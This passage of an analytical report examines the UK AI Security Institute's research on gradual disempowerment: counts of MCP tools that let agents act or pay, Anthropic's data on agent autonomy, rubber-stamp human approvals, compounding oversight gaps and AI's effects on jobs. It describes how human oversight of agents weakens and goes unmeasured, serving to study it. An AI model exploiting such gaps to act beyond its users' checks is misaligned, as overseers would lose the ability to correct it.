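4. It places orders itself, but only for shares on her list and for up to £500 at a time.
5. It trades any share, at any time, with all the money in the account.

The biggest practical change comes between levels 3 and 4, because up to that point a bad suggestion has no effect unless she accepts it. But if she confirms every order without reading it, she has already handed over the decision at level 3.

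AISI found that a growing share of the finance servers developers published each month from December 2024 to July 2025 could execute transactions. The share rose fastest between June and July. AISI called this "an early sign" that people were giving AI systems broader powers to act in critical sectors.

That is a fair reading of what developers were publishing, but AISI went further in its executive summary, saying that people were increasingly entrusting agents with "high-stakes activities such as asset transfers". The researchers had counted new listings, not transfers, and had not checked whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed. The sharp rise at the end also happened in a single month, and MCP was so new that a few busy developers could have shifted the monthly shares.

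Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Counting servers can't measure this, since one server might move millions of pounds and another none.

### A count of 177,000 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extended the method from finance to tools of every kind. Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that had attracted no interest from other users, and servers that did not clearly describe any tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

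An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each tool by whether it reads information, analyses it or acts on something outside the agent. It also matched each tool to a type of work in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and tasks. It labelled each server as either narrow, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser.

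To check these labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 78% of the time on the type of work. They agreed only 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, which is weak for a choice between two options. Stein also reports a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for reading, analysing and acting but 0.3 for general-purpose servers, so the first classification is much more reliable.

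Stein then found monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers in two registries that programmers use to install software.

| What the tool does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads information | Searches for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Analyses information | Works through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Acts on something | Sends cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

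About half of the published tools only read, but programmers mostly downloaded tools that act. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers, puts the starting share at 24%, which makes little difference to the trend. The share rose more steeply among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

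The data mainly cover software and other IT work, which accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Only 2% of tools were for regulation and public safety, and 1% for healthcare. The study therefore contains very little about the public institutions where a loss of human influence would matter most.

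To estimate the stakes, Stein used an O\*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern. But an occupation's score can overstate the stakes of a tool's work. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less serious parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

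### Counting the tools that can pay

The number of servers that could make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers grew about as fast as everything else. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where the user may have no way to reverse a mistaken transfer.

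Stein scored payment servers from 0 to 4. A server that can only view bank accounts scores 1, and one that creates a payment request for someone else to complete scores 2. A server that pays through a company such as Stripe scores 3, and one that pays directly, for instance with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, scores 4.

Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run any command on a computer and control the mouse and keyboard, scores 0 because payment is not its purpose. An agent with those abilities could still open a browser and pay from an account the user had left logged in. As programmers switch to general-purpose tools, a count of payment servers will miss more of the payments that agents can make. Stein acknowledges more broadly that one can learn little from such tools about the sector or task in which people use them.

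### An early warning for regulators

Stein proposes that governments use these counts to find developments worth investigating. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. If a regulator saw a rise in payment tools, it could interview banks or ask AI companies for usage records. Regulators and developers could also require a person to authenticate large transfers and other consequential actions.

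AISI built the monitor with the Bank of England, and its dashboard shows monthly installations. Financial authorities might use such data to prepare for a bank run in which many agents withdraw money at once. Imperfect data is reasonable to use for early scanning, because a false alarm may lead to no more than a few unnecessary interviews. Stein presents tool counts as complementing surveys and usage records, which are slower or harder to obtain but can show more precisely who is using agents.

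### Why a tool is not a decision

Developers can publish a tool that nobody uses. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026) draws on a software vendor's December 2025 survey of 300 senior technical leaders at large enterprises in three industries. Stacklok reported that only 3% of those in financial services were using MCP in production and 12% had a formal pilot. The 3% figure is imprecise because it must represent fewer than ten people, but it suggests that routine use in large financial firms lagged well behind the supply of tools.

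Downloads are better evidence of interest than listings, but they count installations, not use. A programmer who sets up a server on ten machines may add ten downloads, while someone who switches on a ready-made connection in a chatbot may add none. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The figures also depend heavily on a few products. In one of the two registries, 13 servers received 79% of the downloads, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the results.

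To convert downloads into shares, Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, because outsiders could not see which tools an agent called. If someone installed the four-tool calendar server only to view her appointments, three-quarters of her recorded use would count as action. The 65% therefore describes the abilities people install for their agents, which may differ a great deal from what the agents do.

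Even perfect records of agents' actions would not show who made the decisions. A man who chooses a train and tells an agent to buy the ticket has handed over a chore. A manager who has an agent read 400 job applications and interviews only the ten people it recommends has handed over much of a decision, even though the agent needed only tools that read. So people could lose a good deal of influence without any increase in the use of action tools, and even a large increase would not necessarily mean they had given up any choices that matter to them.

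Another gap is private internal systems, which public lists of tools would not normally include. *Using single sign on and MCP to safely connect AI to live government data* (Department for Business and Trade, May 2026) describes an internal MCP server that links the department's AI tool to its customer records. Investment advisers can use it to ask about the department's dealings with companies. The server is known only because the department wrote about it. Banks and ministries are likely to keep their most consequential systems private for good security reasons.

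Stein anticipated several of these objections. The study treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do and puts more weight on trends than on totals. The shift towards action also appears among servers from registered companies, which received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so hobbyists' projects do not fully explain it. Smithery's records, which include servers that users never download, showed a similar concentration, with IT making up about 80% of use.

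These are good answers to doubts about whose servers people were downloading, but they are less helpful for determining how much people were delegating. Counting private systems would raise the estimate and excluding idle tools would lower it, so the lower bound applies only to the range of actions available.

The method may also become less useful over time. The share of new servers showing signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026. A server that takes minutes to make is weaker evidence of demand. Stein notes that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own whenever they need them.

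### Records from AI developers

AI companies can see which tools agents call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, far below its share of downloads in Stein's study. This difference supports the suspicion that downloads overrepresent programmers.

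About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures count against an alarming interpretation of Stein's results, but they neither confirm nor contradict the trend, because Anthropic did not report how the balance between reading and acting had changed. Stein also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By late 2025, tool use had grown to about 15% of the text processed there. This supports the view that agents were using more tools, but the data also don't separate reading from acting.

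Anthropic sells agents and used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated, or whether a customer's staff checked an agent's work later. Claude rated autonomous cryptocurrency trading 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy on average but only 2.2 for risk, whereas Stein uses cryptocurrency transfers as an example of a high-stakes action.

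Anthropic had more detailed records for Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

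That interpretation is plausible, but people who use an agent 750 times may have been unusually willing to trust it from the start. Interruptions aren't always supervision either, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People also seem to check agents less on work that is harder to check. On Anthropic's wider platform, some human involvement accompanied 87% of calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones.

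### Whether small gaps add up

Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that small gaps do not look like a problem until they add up. He says that as organisations build AI into more of their processes, these gaps could cause a gradual loss of visibility and control. This is a reason to worry even if most individual uses are harmless. Wallich and his colleagues call the difference between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs "AI safety debt". He now works at the Constellation Institute, a US non-profit focused on AI safety, and was giving his own views.

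Suppose a welfare office uses five AI systems in turn to sort letters, update addresses, check incomes, look for fraud and stop payments. Staff can explain what each system does in 98% of cases. If the unexplained cases occur independently, staff can explain every step for only about 90% of claims (0.98⁵), even though each system's manager can truthfully report 98%.

The gaps might not add up this way. If the same difficult claims confuse every system, the total could stay close to 2%. A later check might also catch an earlier mistake. Wallich has not measured which of these happens in practice, so his argument is a hypothesis that government departments could test.

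*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests for permission. Approval rates alone would not show whether people read the requests, just as the drop in the planning officers' changes to AI drafts did not show whether the officers were still reading them.

Officials in the welfare office might approve 93% of an agent's proposals in its first year and 98% in its third. If the agent's error rate stayed at 7%, by the third year they would be letting through at least five errors in every 100 proposals. To check whether the error rate had changed, the department would need independent experts to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's proposals. It could also add harmless, deliberate errors to a training exercise and record how many the officials caught.

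Data on overrides should include how much effort it takes to disagree. If officials can accept a proposal with one click but must write a page for a manager to reject it, they may reject fewer proposals simply because they are busy. The department would also have to record whether each override improved the decision, since an official who often overrules a reliable system is not necessarily providing better oversight.

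Useful measures of reversal are how many people try to undo a decision, how many succeed and how long it takes. A small number of appeals could mean that the office makes few mistakes or that claimants don't know a machine was involved. The department could also have some offices process claims without the agent for a week to test whether it can still take the work back.

Auditors would need linked records that follow each claim through every system to test whether gaps accumulate. The department could introduce the systems at different times in different offices, choosing the order at random, and compare offices with two systems to offices with four or five. If staff could trace fewer claims and correct fewer mistakes as the number of systems rose, the results would support Wallich's argument. If both measures held steady over several years, his argument would be much weaker.

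AI developers hold some of the data on approvals and interruptions, but they can't see whether a claimant later won an appeal. Government departments hold that information, so for public services AISI would depend more on cooperation from other parts of government than from AI companies.

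## Jobs, productivity and the limits of the institute's scope

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends most heavily on its claims about work, but AISI paid less and less attention to the subject during 2025. By the summer, AISI had moved the labour market from the risks it planned to model to the subjects it was only interested in monitoring. In December, it left most economic effects out of its Frontier AI Trends Report.

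### Which effects on society counted

The AI Security Institute wrote in its Trends Report that combining technical testing with risk analysis let it identify social impacts "closely coupled with capability progress, as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The report covered political persuasion and information, emotional dependence, and AI agents in critical sectors such as finance. Two years earlier, the government had suggested that the institute might find ways to measure "diffuse" effects on society.

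The line between what is inside and outside AISI's scope is hard to draw. AISI included emotional dependence, although its own trial had made people more attached to a model by changing its manner, with little change in what it could do. Whether AI can replace a worker depends much more directly on its capabilities, and the same document reported on capabilities relevant to hiring programmers. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time.

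A better reason for the distinction is that AISI can't run a randomised trial on the labour market. Whether a firm cuts jobs also depends on interest rates, demand for its products and employment law, which AISI's tests do not cover.

### Barriers to automating most cognitive work

AISI tracked progress towards AI that can do most human cognitive work, which is one condition for gradual disempowerment. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identified eight signs of such progress, drawing on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside AISI, and a workshop with the institute's researchers.

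AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary published in October 2025, reports that most interviewees thought scaling up language models would be enough to reach this point. Other experts believe it will take fundamentally new methods. The researchers chose interviewees who mostly favoured the first view because they wanted to study what might happen fairly soon, and AISI warns that the results don't represent the full range of expert opinion. The choice suits an early-warning exercise, though a more sceptical group might have named deeper obstacles.

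One barrier was that some work is hard to check. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, whereas the results of a business strategy may take years to appear. AI systems also struggled in messy, realistic settings. When Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, the business made no profit.

Reliability was another barrier because small errors accumulate over long tasks. If errors were independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Some interviewees thought AI would also need to keep learning on the job, as new employees do. Most agreed that AI rarely produced original scientific ideas.

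In October 2025, people still had an advantage over AI on tasks lasting more than a few hours. AISI cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. That estimate may already be too slow, because by May 2026 AISI was reporting that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete in its own tests had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased.

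AISI took no position on whether automating most cognitive work would be desirable. It noted that AI capable of this might exist for a considerable time before employers used it widely. Workers would still have some leverage during that delay, so its length matters to the dispute over whether people would resist in time. The study is about technical barriers and does not estimate how long the delay would last.

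### A trial of four workplace tasks

Less than seven weeks after the Trends Report, however, AISI published *AI and the future of work*, which describes a pilot trial it ran alongside the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. AISI called the study an early output of the Unit's "AISI-based research arm".

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US occupational database that Stein later used to classify agent tools. O\*NET sorts general work activities into four categories: taking in information, producing output, dealing with others, and mental processes. In each category, they chose the activity found in the most occupations and built a task around it that required no specialist knowledge.

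Researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to work either with a leading language model released in early 2025 or without AI. An AI system graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades.

| Task | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
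| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | 23% higher | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Organising, planning and prioritising | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Interpreting information for others | No reliable difference | 42% less | 102% higher |
| All four tasks | 25% higher | No reliable difference | 61% higher |

Points per minute is the score divided by the time taken, so gains of 25% in score and 61% in points per minute imply that people with AI took about 22% less time, if AISI calculated its averages in the same way throughout. With 500 people spread over four tasks, the trial could not distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

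Points per minute is also a crude measure. A score of 10 in five minutes counts the same as a score of 20 in ten, but a manager might have no use for half a safety report, even if it was produced quickly.

AISI suggests that AI did not help with planning because that task called for open-ended strategic proposals, while the others had more definite answers. Human and AI graders also agreed least on the planning task (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.82 on the other tasks), so inconsistent grading may have hidden a gain.

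AISI treats all the results as preliminary. The four activities occur in every one of the UK's 412 occupational groups, but AISI could not say whether faster or better work on them would make whole occupations more productive. In an earlier trial, the Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 1,000 staff and found that it saved most of them time, but found no evidence that it made them more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

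The pilot compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it measured how much AI helped them. AISI also planned to have AI agents attempt the tasks with minimal human input, which would provide more evidence about whether AI could replace people. As of 26 October 2026, AISI had listed no follow-up on its blog.

### Why a productivity gain may not help workers

A worker's bargaining power depends on how hard it would be for her employer to manage without her and how easily she could find another job. How much she produces affects both but does not fully determine either.

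Suppose an insurance company employs ten people to explain its decisions to customers, and AI cuts the time for each letter by 42%, as in the fourth task. The company could now do the same work with six people. The other four would be looking for work, so the six who stayed might find it harder to ask for a raise. If there were enough demand, the company could instead keep all ten and send about 70% more letters. Each employee would then be worth more to the company and might get a raise. The productivity gain measured in AISI's trial would be the same in both cases.

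AI could also make the letters so easy to write that the company no longer needed experienced staff. Each employee would then produce more but be easier to replace.

Pay can fall even when AI saves little work. In Geo News' *'My job is going'* (2026), a British translator, Jessica Spengler, said that some publishers offered her less than she had earned ten years before. Another, Holly Parsons, said that translators hired to correct machine translations often had to redo them completely but still received the reduced rate. These are individual accounts, and in the same article the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink says that higher productivity could instead create jobs by lowering prices and increasing demand.

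To find out who gains, researchers would need to compare pay with the value of what workers produce, and follow people who lose their jobs. They could also ask whether staff have any say over how their employer uses AI. A study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, backed by the Trades Union Congress, came close to asking this. Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI has already cost them a job* reports that 20% of workers said AI had improved their working lives and 21% said it had made their jobs worse. Another 4% believed they had lost a job to it, though people cannot always know why an employer let them go. The think tank wanted the law to require employers to consult staff before introducing AI that could significantly affect their jobs.

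### Who studies jobs inside government

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit on 28 January 2026. It was to monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs and advise on when to introduce new policies (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The Unit sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, like AISI at the time, and was meant to coordinate action by the Treasury and the departments for work, education and business.

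A panel of outside experts advised it. According to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*, the members included the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, a representative of the employers' group the CBI, and the leader of the Prospect trade union. The programme's principles described work as fundamental to human dignity but also prioritised economic growth through AI adoption. Those aims could conflict if firms used AI to grow with fewer workers.

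The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) came out on the day of the launch. About 70% of UK workers had jobs with tasks that AI could do or help with, and in roughly half of those jobs AI was more likely to replace human labour. But only about one firm in five used AI or planned to.

The government concluded that researchers had not yet established AI as the cause of a fall in hiring. Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in less exposed ones, but rising interest rates had hit many of the same industries. Detailed Danish records showed no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours.

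The Unit intended to publish regular indicators if other departments agreed. They would cover wages, employment, job creation, differences between groups of workers and the tax base, and would use AISI's research to track what AI could do. A falling share of tax from wages would be an early sign that the state was becoming less dependent on its workers, which is a central step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

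This assessment and AISI's pilot appear to be the Unit's main publications so far. The government broke up the Unit's host department in July, and it has since become harder to tell who is responsible for the subject. Asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, pointed on 30 November to an extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026). That body is to study productivity, growth, employment and living standards, including how the effects vary by region, generation and social background.

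Western gave no figures for graduate or entry-level jobs and did not mention the Future of Work Unit. The economics institute now seems responsible for the main research question, but it may have absorbed the Unit, replaced it or been added alongside it.

Planning for job losses is a separate task. A contingency plan for "unprecedented" losses is the main priority of Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to Polish Express' *Bezprecedensowa utrata miejsc pracy z powodu AI. Jaki będzie plan awaryjny?*. He saw no cause for alarm yet, but warned that official statistics might miss part of the change, because firms that automate tasks do not always link their staffing decisions to AI.

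### Should a security institute study work?

In its 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute said it considered whether the most advanced AI made a risk worse, and whether a government-backed research body was best placed to deliver solutions. Job replacement fits the first consideration well, but people can reasonably disagree about the second because other public bodies also study the economy.

Government economists can use tax and payroll records, and they have experience separating the effects of new technology from those of a recession. AISI is good at testing models and running experiments with volunteers, but neither would explain why a particular firm stopped hiring. People take AISI's warnings seriously partly because it has measured the risks it warns about. Moving researchers to labour economics would also have taken them away from problems that few other public bodies can study,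 in a year when AI agents attacked real organisations.

But employment statistics reflect the effects of earlier AI systems. AISI often tests models before their release, so if agents became able to do most of a payroll clerk's work, it could warn people before employers found out. Without such tests, economists have to rely on estimates of which jobs are exposed to AI, and the UK government acknowledges that nobody has extensively checked these estimates against real outcomes. If AISI ignored employment altogether, there might be nobody testing the most advanced systems who also studies slow changes in employment.

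Judging by the pilot, a sensible compromise would be for AISI to run the experiments and economists to study the wider effects. AISI has made little use of its early access so far, since the model in the pilot was about a year old when the results came out. AISI could give the same tasks to agents built on each major new model. The economics institute could then check whether hiring and pay later fell in the occupations that depend most on those tasks. Western did not mention any link between the two institutes in the answer.

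Even that research could miss a loss of influence among workers. A company might pay its staff well and still be able to replace anyone who objected to its decisions. Employment and living standards would then look healthy while workers had less say. Bargaining power does not appear in AISI's plans for labour-market research, the Unit's proposed indicators or Western's description of the economics institute.
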